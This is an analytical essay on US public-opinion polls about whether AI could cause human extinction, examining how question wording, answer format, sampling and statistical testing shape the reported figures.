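Public First's respondents had to pick from a list of odds. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities instead let people write down any probability, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, asked college graduates much the same question and got a median of 2%. When it asked them again in another format, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

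### Within ten years or fifty

Rethink Priorities first used a verbal scale. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next ten years, and then within fifty.

| Answer | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all likely | 66% | 46% |
| Only slightly likely, or no opinion (by subtraction) | 25% | 32% |
| Moderately likely or more | 9% | 22% |

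The 66% refers to the next ten years. It is easy to misread because Rethink Priorities repeated it in its June report without the time horizon, just before presenting estimates for 2100. The 46% is a better comparison for a question about 2100, then 77 years away.

A person with the same view of the danger should give a higher probability of extinction within fifty years than within ten. If the chance is 2% each decade, the chance within fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. That difference could easily move a person's answer from "not at all likely" to "only slightly likely".

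Far more people expected very capable AI than expected extinction. In the April survey, 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. At least 45% of adults must therefore have thought this without also thinking extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years.

Elsey and Moss also looked for signs that people were misreporting their views. Someone might play down a fear of extinction to avoid sounding unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid sounding naive. They asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people have less reason to be dishonest about the views of others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held this view themselves. Some respondents may have kept quiet about their fears, but people may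 also be bad at guessing small percentages. When the right answer is 9%, a guess can be up to 91 points too high but at most 9 points too low.

### From an online pool to the US population

Respondents in both surveys came from Prolific, an opt-in panel that pays people to take part in research. The April invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI. Respondents had to pass two checks that they were reading the questions.

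Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) instead of ordinary weighting. They fitted a model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted the answer for every combination of traits (Republican men over 65 who live in Ohio and have a degree, for example) and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of such people in the country. Most of the population figures came from a large Census Bureau survey. That survey doesn't cover party, so the researchers estimated party membership from a Harvard election study.

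To illustrate the second step with a single trait, suppose that 60% of a sample but only 35% of the population has a degree, and that 5% of graduates and 12% of everyone else think extinction moderately likely.

Unadjusted: 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 12% = 7.8%

Adjusted: 0.35 × 5% + 0.65 × 12% = 9.6%

With only two groups, ordinary weighting would give the same result. MRP is useful when there are thousands of combinations and some contain one respondent or none. The model then uses the answers of similar people instead of giving one person a very large weight.

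Like weighting, MRP can't correct for traits it leaves out, and internet use was one of them. About 7% of Americans never went online in 2021, and an online survey misses them all. Elsey and Moss also tried weights that accounted for internet use, and the results hardly changed. Where there was a difference, people who went online less often tended to be more concerned about AI. Even if everyone who never goes online thought extinction moderately likely, the ten-year figure would rise only from 9% to about 15%. It is harder to rule out a difference in temperament between people who sign up for research studies and people who don't.

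A version of the report that Rethink Priorities posted on a forum dates the survey to April 14 in its summary but to April 21 in its appendix. The interviews took place either three or ten days after YouGov's April poll, and either gap is too short to matter much when comparing the two polls.

### Why the average was 26% and the most common answer 1%

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After a similar adjustment, it estimated that the mean answer among US adults was 26%, the median 15% and the most common about 1%. It also estimated that about 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

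Fifteen invented respondents can reproduce all of these figures. Suppose they gave the following percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, **15**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 80, 95

The mean of the fifteen answers is 26% (390 / 15), and the median, the eighth answer, is 15%. The most common answer is 1%, and two of the fifteen people (13%) said zero.

The mean is much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers, and nobody could answer below zero to balance them. The last two respondents account for 175 of the 390 points. If both had said 60%, the mean would have dropped to 22%, while the median and the most common answer would have stayed the same. Changes to the lowest answers affect the mean much less. If the three people who answered 1% had said one in a million instead, the mean would have fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

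A reporter could use the same data to write that Americans put the chance of extinction at 26%, the average estimate, or at 1%, the most common one. Rethink Priorities warned that the average could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution. When it described the survey in a later report, Rethink Priorities (2024) mentioned the 1% first. The most common answer is also a weak summary. In the invented group, for example, only three of the fifteen people gave it, and more than half put the risk at 15% or higher. The median is the best single figure here, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are or on how people round the lowest ones.

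The June median is hard to reconcile with the April survey. In April, 46% thought extinction within fifty years "not at all likely". In June, half of adults put the chance by 2100 at 15% or more. If views had stayed the same and people had used words and numbers consistently, they would have to call any chance up to almost 15% "not at all likely". The longer period in the June question explains some of the difference, because at a constant yearly risk, a 15% chance over 77 years is equivalent to a 10% chance over fifty. But few people would call a 10% chance that everyone dies "not at all likely".

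Between the surveys, at the end of May, prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The June survey showed respondents this statement, and an estimated 59% of adults agreed with it while 26% disagreed. If respondents read the statement before giving their estimates, it may have raised those estimates.

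Asking for a percentage may also have raised the estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny but not zero will probably write 1%, because people seldom use fractions of a percent. Others may write 50% to mean they have no idea. Rethink Priorities cautioned that giving a probability doesn't prove that a person understands what it implies, and expected the answers to depend heavily on how the question was asked.

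### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of a tournament held from June through October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the risk of human extinction from AI and other causes.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Most were from the UK and the US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. They don't represent the American public, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with Rethink Priorities' results. But a representative sample matters less for testing how a change of format affects people's answers.

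In the first survey, the graduates answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same pool ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction from AI |
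|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" after the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. No argument in the tournament changed estimates nearly as much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion had not materially changed either group's views, even though participants had an incentive to present their best arguments.

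In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. At 2%, extinction from AI by 2100 would be twice as likely as an American dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime chance of about 1 in 100, while at 1 in 30 million it would be a hundred times less likely than being killed by lightning. The graduates probably would not have accepted what either number implies.

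The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes together changed much less, from 40% in the first format to 50% in the second. This ratio doesn't show what a typical person thinks, but it suggests that people had a rough idea of how the risks compared and very little idea of how large they were.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the test in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, whom a journalist had asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction. As Karger remembered it, she said she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%. The median answer in Rethink Priorities' June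 survey was also 15%, so some respondents who gave it may have considered themselves optimists too.

Answers can still show who is more concerned than whom, even if nobody should take the percentages literally. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, people who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely also tended to support a pause in AI research more strongly, after the researchers accounted for other attitudes and demographic traits.

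### The odds format or the examples

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the test can't show which change lowered the estimates. Readers who discussed the result online disagreed about the cause.

Some thought the odds format was enough to explain the difference in answers. People usually see percentages in everyday matters such as elections, where most of the numbers are between 5% and 95%, and odds in discussions of lotteries and freak accidents. A person who believes that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other, and mean the same thing. "1 in 1,000" also sounds like a bigger risk than "0.1%" to some people, so they may choose a larger X in "1 in X" to express the same belief.

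Others blamed anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The examples included several very small probabilities, which respondents may reasonably have taken as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Examples can also help people say what they mean. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was about 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate more accurate because she compared the two dangers instead of copying the lightning figure.

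If the graduates had used the examples in this way, 1 in 30 million might express their beliefs better than 2%. The institute partly tested this by removing the rarest events from the list and asking again. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability that remained. Someone who believed the risk was 1 in 30 million should have stayed close to that number whatever was on the list, so the list largely determined these people's answers. Karger noted that they may have been badly calibrated or may simply have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, their odds were like the lowest option on a verbal scale and do not measure a probability. Karger did not say what share of the sample they made up.

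Public First's March 2023 poll is further evidence that the odds format was not the main cause. It used odds without listing examples of rare events, and the median answer was 1 in 100. But its fixed options, which stopped at 1 in 10,000, may also have anchored answers. The examples probably account for most of the drop, though the odds format may have made it easier for respondents to write such small numbers.

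Asking for a percentage can also distort the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, explains that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks them to think about the event, and then give it too much weight. If so, a question about AI and extinction would inflate the estimate it is meant to measure. A scale from 0 to 100 adds to the problem, because people who answer in whole numbers can't give a probability between 0% and 1%.

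### How to separate the two causes

A pollster could find the cause by randomly assigning new respondents to four versions of the question. If only one of the two changes mattered, the medians should look roughly like this:

| Version | If only the odds format mattered | If only the examples mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no examples | 2% | 2% |
| Percentages, rare examples | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
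| "1 in X", no examples | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
| "1 in X", rare examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

The institute's two surveys correspond to the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same results. Surveys matching the middle rows would distinguish between them. If the median fell partway in both middle rows, the format and the examples would each have some effect. If it fell only in the last row, the examples would lower the median only when people can easily write down tiny probabilities.

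The examples in each version would have to use the same notation as the answers, with lightning at 1 in 300,000 in one and about 0.0003% in the other. The respondents would have to be new, since some of the graduates may have changed their estimates simply because they were asked a second time.

Two more versions could use only common events as examples, such as a coin landing tails or a die landing on five. If people anchor on the examples, their estimates should stay high even in the "1 in X" format.

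Such an experiment would explain the drop, but to learn which format gives better probabilities, researchers need questions with known answers. They could ask people for the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, vary the format and the examples, and see which version brings answers closest to the true figures. Morris also proposed checking whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they compare tiny probabilities, and testing their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the true odds.

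By September 2024 the institute had begun a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger said some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers about rare events, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he did not know whether the result would hold up. No published study appears to have compared all four versions for extinction from AI.

A method that works for lightning might not work for extinction, because there are records of lightning deaths but none of AI wiping out humanity. Karger suggested approaching the problem in steps, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now. Forecasters could still use past deaths, but they would also have to consider how technology might change the risk.

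## YouGov's repeated question, 2023 to 2026

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", rather than asking for a probability. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in the first poll to 36% by late 2024, then rose to 45% by spring 2026. In September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. In 2023 the two groups had been almost equally concerned.

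### From 46% to 36% and back

Respondents can say they are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. The headline share combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Headline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
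| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

On the first day, YouGov (2023) asked so many people the question that random sampling would usually move the result by less than a point. Every later sample was less than a tenth as large. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, concern had fallen by 3 points. The 36% for late 2024 comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which gives only the total. These readings are up to a year apart, so they don't show when in 2024 the decline happened.

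The share of respondents who were very concerned stayed between 14% and 19% throughout. If only they were counted, the series would look much flatter and would not support a headline that nearly half of Americans were worried.

The share of people who were not concerned changed more. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 49% were not very or not at all concerned and 37% were concerned. A year later, YouGov (2026) found 38% unconcerned and 45% concerned. The unconcerned share fell by 11 points while the concerned share rose by 8, and the don't-know share grew from 15% to 18%. Among people with an opinion, concern rose from 43% to 54%, about the same as the 53% in the first poll.

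### The April 2023 repeat

In the first poll, YouGov asked two other questions before the one about extinction. One was about the chance that AI would overtake human intelligence. The other was about a pause in AI development and mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". These questions may have led some people to express more concern. The poll's wording also implied that extinction from AI was possible.

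Critics raised these problems on social media and in the press, and within days YouGov ran a second poll with several changes.

| Change in the second poll | Likely effect on concern |
|---|---|
| Dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence | Lower |
| Moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction | Lower |
| Let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race | Lower |
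| Asked first about the end of humanity from any cause | Probably higher |
| Asked about eight other threats as well | Unclear |
| Interviewed adult citizens instead of all adults | Very small |

Asking about other threats could make people less worried about AI, which may look harmless beside nuclear war, or more worried, because a list of disasters may put them in a gloomy mood.

Concern was 46% again, which is good evidence that the first result was not simply a product of the two questions before it. But YouGov made all the changes at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. If the old introduction raised concern by 5 points, and starting the new survey with the end of humanity also raised it by 5, the two polls would agree but both would be too high. The repeat was also too small to detect a net effect of less than about 3 points.

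The results suggest that question order may have affected support for a pause. In the first poll, 69% supported a six-month pause. In the repeat, YouGov gave the same wording to about a third of respondents, after the questions about extinction, and 61% of them supported a pause. The margin of error for a group that size is about 5 points by the simple formula and perhaps 7 after weighting, so the 8-point drop is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The repeat also came a week later, and some of the initial enthusiasm after the open letter calling for a pause may have worn off.

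In the repeat, YouGov skipped the question about concern for the 10% of respondents who had already said that extinction from AI was impossible. They still count in the total on which the 46% is based. Leaving them out would have raised the share to 51%, and concern would have seemed to jump by 5 points in a week.

Responses about the other threats help show that even mild concern is enough for a person to be counted. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and 31% were concerned about a global inability to have children. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, only 2% chose an alien invasion and 16% chose AI. Evidently, many people who are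 "somewhat concerned" about a threat don't consider it one of the most likely causes of extinction.

### The conjunction effect

In the April repeat, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 43% who were concerned about the human race ending from any cause.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Suppose someone puts the chance that a former employee will rob a certain bank this year at 10%, and the chance that anyone will rob it at 5%. This can't be right, because every robbery by a former employee is also a robbery. In the same way,

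P(AI ends humanity) ≤ P(anything ends humanity)

People make this mistake because a specific event is easier to picture. A question about AI may remind a respondent of a film or a news story, while a general question about the end of humanity may bring nothing in particular to mind.

The 3-point gap is too small to prove much, but the results for all nine threats are stronger evidence. 17% of respondents were less than somewhat concerned about every threat, so the other 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of them ending humanity. At least 40% of respondents must therefore have been concerned about a specific threat ending humanity but not about the end of humanity in general.

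The rule applies only to probabilities, so a person can follow it and still mind extinction by AI more than extinction by an asteroid, perhaps because humans would be to blame. But this doesn't explain why someone would worry about AI killing everyone and not worry about everyone dying. The order of the questions might explain it, since the general question came first and respondents may have become more concerned as they went through the list.

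A later YouGov survey found a similar gap. In February and early March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should have been at least as high. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error of about 5 points for comparing two separate samples, so it could be due to chance.

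If naming a cause makes people more concerned, the 46% overstates how many people worry about extinction when no cause is mentioned. This matters less for the trend, because YouGov named AI in every poll in the series. If doing so adds the same number of points each time, it doesn't affect the change from one poll to another.

### Testing the rise from 37% to 43%

YouGov (2025) reported in June that concern had risen from 37% to 43% since March. A significance test estimates how often random sampling would produce a difference at least this large between two polls if opinion had not changed.

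The first step is to allow for weighting. In March the weights had a standard deviation of 0.921, which gives a design effect of

1 + 0.921² = 1.85

For June, the design effect can be estimated from the margin of error. YouGov published a margin of about 4 points, while the simple formula gives 2.94:

(4 / 2.94)² = 1.85

Dividing each sample's size by its design effect gives the size of an equally informative random sample. That size is about 612 for the 1,132 interviews in March and about 601 for the 1,112 in June.

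The standard error of the difference between the polls is

√(0.37 × 0.63 / 612 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 601) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Dividing the rise of 6 points by 2.8 gives 2.1. By convention, pollsters call a change statistically significant if this number is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a larger one in only 5% of cases. A value of 2.1 corresponds to about 3%. The 95% range for the true rise runs from about half a point to 11.5 points.

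The rise therefore barely passes the test. Without the allowance for weighting, the result would have been 2.9, with a probability of about 0.4%, and the evidence for a real change would have looked much stronger.

Rounding alone could reverse the test's result. A published 37% can be anything from 36.5% to 37.5%, and 43% anything from 42.5% to 43.5%, so the rise was between 5 and 7 points. A 5-point rise would fail the test, with a value of 1.8, while a 7-point rise would pass comfortably, with 2.5.

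The 5% threshold also makes sense only for a comparison chosen in advance. The seven readings in the table form 21 pairs. Even if opinion had never changed, on average about one of those pairs would pass the test by chance, and a reporter looking for a change would probably find it.

The neighbouring polls make a real rise more believable. Concern was 36% and 37% in the two polls before the summer of 2025, and 43% and 45% in the next two. Combining each pair into one larger sample gives a rise of 7.5 points and a test value of 3.8, which would be very unlikely by chance. The test value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

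The conclusion also depends on the starting point. Concern rose by 8 points between March 2025 and spring 2026, but that left it a point below its April 2023 level, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

### Changes in the samples and questionnaires

The significance test assumes that the question, the population and the way of finding respondents stayed the same, but some of these changed during the series.

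All the respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel. In the April 2023 repeat, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If people who sign up for online surveys are more likely to use AI, the panel may have overstated concern. In Elsey and Moss's survey, however, concern tended to be higher among people who went online less. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but the bias may have changed over time.

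The two largest surveys covered all adults, while the others covered only adult citizens. Nanji described the late 2024 respondents as adults, but YouGov's note on methods specifies adult citizens. This difference in who was surveyed can't explain the whole drop from 43% to 36% between November 2023 and late 2024. Even if non-citizens made up a tenth of adults and all of them were concerned, adding them to the later sample would have raised the figure only to 42%.

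The surrounding questions are a bigger problem. In April 2023 the extinction question was the third of three. In March 2025 it was the tenth in YouGov's published results, after a list of 15 possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and dangerous weapons. In spring 2026 it was the thirtieth, after questions about whether AI might become conscious and who should be liable if it encouraged people to harm themselves. The question just before it in the published results asked whether respondents trusted military leaders or AI more to decide on the use of deadly force. Such questions could easily have made the end of the human race seem more plausible.

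This objection applies less to questions near the start of both surveys. In those, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% in March 2025 to 46% in spring 2026, but the share describing themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI was 47% both times. The rise in concern about extinction may therefore be partly real and partly due to the longer questionnaire.

YouGov also left 103 questions out of its published results in March 2025 and 55 in spring 2026. Some of them may have come before the AI questions and influenced the answers.

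### The groups behind the total

The 8-point rise between March 2025 and spring 2026 was very uneven. These figures are sums of the rounded shares for "very" and "somewhat" concerned, so they may be off by a point.

| Group | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 27% | 43% | +16 |
| Aged 30–44 | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| Aged 45–64 | 41% | 48% | +7 |
| Aged 65 and over | 35% | 44% | +9 |
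| Democrats | 38% | 52% | +14 |
| Independents | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Republicans | 35% | 48% | +13 |

The increases among young adults, Democrats and Republicans are larger than their margins of error, which are about 9 or 10 points after weighting. The other changes could be due to chance. Concern rose by nearly the same amount among Democrats and Republicans and did not rise among independents, so party polarisation does not explain the increase.

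The figures for young adults are especially unstable. In the April 2023 repeat, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Less than two years later, the shares were 27% and 35% respectively. The 33-point drop among young adults is far too large to be sampling error, even if the repeat included only 150 of them. Either young Americans became much less concerned about AI or YouGov was reaching a different kind of young person. In the overall figure, the small rise among older people partly offset the drop among young adults.

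### Liberals, conservatives and "Americans"

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared the latest results with those from 2023:

| Group | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, but liberals were 17 points ahead in 2026. If each group had about 300 respondents both times, the margin of error for a change within a group would be about 11 points after weighting. The rise among liberals is well outside that margin. The 1-point fall among conservatives is well within it, and is compatible with a true rise of as much as 10 points.

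Conservatives' concern may have changed between 2023 and 2026 in ways that comparing only those two dates can't show. Among Republicans, a group that overlaps with conservatives but is not the same, concern rose from 35% in March 2025 to 48% a year later. If conservatives followed a similar path, their concern fell after 2023 and then recovered, while liberals' concern recovered and kept rising.

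Another question from the same month showed a wider political gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. That question covered all risks, so respondents could have been thinking of job losses or misinformation.

How worried the right appears depends heavily on the question. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while only 44% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about it. The two results can both be true, because one question asked about risk and the other about concern.

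YouGov's summary of the September results gives no total for the whole public, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that 30% of adults are liberals, 35% are conservatives and 35% are moderates or unsure of their ideology. The total then depends on this last group:

| Concern among everyone else | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 38%, like independents in spring 2026 | 47% |
| 44%, like conservatives | 49% |
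| 61%, like liberals | 55% |

On these assumptions the total was probably around half, which would be the highest in the series. But readers could learn little from it about how most groups had changed. At 30% of the population, liberals would add almost 6 points to the total with their 19-point rise, and conservatives would subtract less than half a point. If nobody else had changed their minds, concern among Americans would have risen by 5 points since 2023, and nearly everyone who had become more concerned would be a liberal.

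The makeup of the groups may also have changed. YouGov compared people who called themselves liberal in 2023 with people who did so in 2026, and some of the 2026 group would have used a different label three years earlier. If moderates who feared AI had started to call themselves liberals, concern among liberals would have risen without anyone becoming more afraid. This is unlikely to explain all of the 19-point rise, but it could explain some of it. To measure how individuals changed, YouGov would have to interview the same people again and group them by the ideology they gave in 2023.

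## Polls that asked whether AI could threaten human survival

YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. Four other polls asked whether AI could threaten humanity or put its future at risk, and each reported a majority. Monmouth University found 55% in January 2023, Reuters/Ipsos 61% that May, the AI Policy Institute 76% in July and Quinnipiac University 73% in September 2026. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could have answered all four polls truthfully and been in the majority each time.

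Three of the pollsters asked about worry or concern:

| Answer | Monmouth, April 2015 | Monmouth, January 2023 | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | – | – | 24% | – |
| Very | 16% | 25% | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat | 28% | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| Not too, or not so | 28% | 28% | – | 14% |
| Not at all | 27% | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| Don't know or no answer | 1% | 0% | about 6% (by subtraction) | about 2% (by subtraction) |
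| Headline share | 44% | 55% | 76% | 73% |

Reuters/Ipsos instead asked people whether they agreed with a statement. 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

### How an unlikely event can still be a threat

Taken literally, "could" covers any chance above zero. It is even easier to agree that AI could become a threat, because a threat may never cause harm, for example if people bring it under control.

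If AI can't cause extinction without first becoming a threat, then

P(extinction) = P(AI becomes a threat) × P(extinction, once AI is a threat)

Three invented respondents show how much their expectations can differ:

| Respondent | Chance that AI becomes a threat | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Ben | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
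| Carla | 95% | 80% | 76% |

All three can agree that AI could threaten human survival. Ben is almost sure it will, but he expects governments to contain the danger. Many people think about nuclear weapons the same way. They accept that these have threatened humanity for decades, and they still save for retirement. Ana and Ben could also say they are concerned without expecting extinction.

But people don't usually take "could" so literally. Someone who says it could rain normally means the chance is high enough to bring an umbrella. So Ana may say no when a pollster asks whether AI could threaten humanity, even though she puts the chance above zero. Agreement probably means something closer to "this is worth taking seriously". Each respondent decides how high the chance has to be for that, and the pollster never learns what level they chose.

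Anyone who expects AI to destroy humanity should also agree that it could, so the share who agreed, about 61%, is an upper limit on the share of Americans who expected this in May 2023. The Reuters/Ipsos result would fit a true share of 5% or 50%.

When a poll asks whether people agree that AI could put humankind's future at risk, disagreement is more informative than agreement. People who disagree must consider the chance negligible, while people who agree might put it anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The Reuters/Ipsos poll is therefore good evidence that only about one American in five dismissed the danger outright, but poor evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

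### Monmouth's question in 2015 and 2023

Monmouth asked people about "machines with artificial intelligence", and how worried they were that these "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Its interviewers reached 281 adults on landlines and 524 on mobile phones from January 26 to 30, 2023, mostly by dialling random numbers.

The rise from 44% to 55% since 2015 came almost entirely from the two ends of the scale. The "very worried" share grew by 9 points and the "not at all worried" share fell by 11, while the two middle answers hardly changed. Both shifts are larger than the margin of error of about 6 points, assuming weighting reduced the 2015 poll's precision as much as the later one's. Few people can have jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The middle shares would also have stayed about the same if many people each moved up one step, because about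 as many would have entered the middle answers as left them.

Between 2015 and 2023, Americans became more worried about the most extreme outcome, but their other opinions about AI stayed almost the same. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good to society went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%.

The share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI also nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%. But Monmouth University found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little or nothing, so greater awareness does not obviously explain the rise.

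Although 55% of respondents were worried about AI threatening human existence, only 41% expected it to do more harm than good. At least 14% of respondents, or a quarter of the worried group, were therefore worried without expecting more harm than good, so they presumably did not expect AI to wipe out humanity. The real number is probably higher, since some of the 41% will have had jobs or privacy in mind.

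Questions earlier in the interview may have made respondents more worried in both years. Interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". They then asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. In 2023, just before the extinction question, they also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. Respondents could reasonably have inferred that AI was dangerous enough to need such regulation.

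Older people were more worried than younger people:

| Age | Worried about a threat to human existence |
|---|---|
| 18–34 | 46% |
| 35–54 | 55% |
| 55 and over | 61% |

This pattern is weak evidence on its own, because the 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups has a margin of error of about 14 points after weighting. But in YouGov's poll of April 2023, less than three months later, adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as people aged 65 and over. The two polls used slightly different age bands, but sampling error can't explain such a complete reversal.

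The age results may differ because the pollsters reached different kinds of people. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that "will cause the end" and "could pose a threat" appeal to different age groups. Monmouth's random sample is a reason to prefer its result, but its age groups were small.

### Reuters/Ipsos and "humankind's future"

The Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 4,415 adults online and ended on May 15, 2023. According to a summary that AI Impacts quotes, the statement people agreed with was that "the uncontrollable effects of AI" could be harmful enough to "risk humankind's future".

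This wording is easy to agree with, because a respondent need only think that the effects *could* be very harmful and that the harm would *risk* the future of humankind. "Humankind's future" is also vaguer than extinction. Someone who feared a permanent dictatorship, or a long decline in which people forgot how to do things for themselves, could have agreed while expecting humans to survive.

In one respect the wording makes agreement harder, because the summary's phrase "the uncontrollable effects of AI" assumes that AI will have such effects. In the same poll, 67% said AI would have consequences that people ultimately couldn't control. If the statement put to respondents used the summary's phrase, the remaining third had no good way to reject that assumption and still answer the rest. Some of them may have disagreed for that reason, and others may have said they were unsure.

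On another question, 52% said that AI was bad for humanity, so at least 9% of respondents agreed that it could put humankind's future at risk but not that it was bad for humanity. Monmouth's poll also found that agreement didn't always go with a negative view of AI.

Question format also affects the results, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. For example, in a 2017 Morning Consult poll listed by AI Impacts, 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, while 31% disagreed. That is a far stronger claim than the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. When people have to compare AI with other dangers, they usually rank it low. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that few people picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

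News reports dropped much of the remaining uncertainty. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) carried the Reuters story, which began by saying that AI "could" put humanity at risk, but the headline left out "could". Business Insider wrote that 61% believed AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". Ana would have agreed with the poll's statement if she took it literally, but she would have rejected both the headline and Business Insider's wording.

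Business Insider also reported that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In the 2026 Politico poll, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk. The questions were different, but the change in wording alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

Reuters and Ipsos asked about the subject again from August 13 to 18, 2025. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reported that 58% thought AI "could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. The share who agreed was 3 points lower than in 2023, but more people gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% agreed in 2023 and 74% in 2025, so views hardly changed if the wording was the same.

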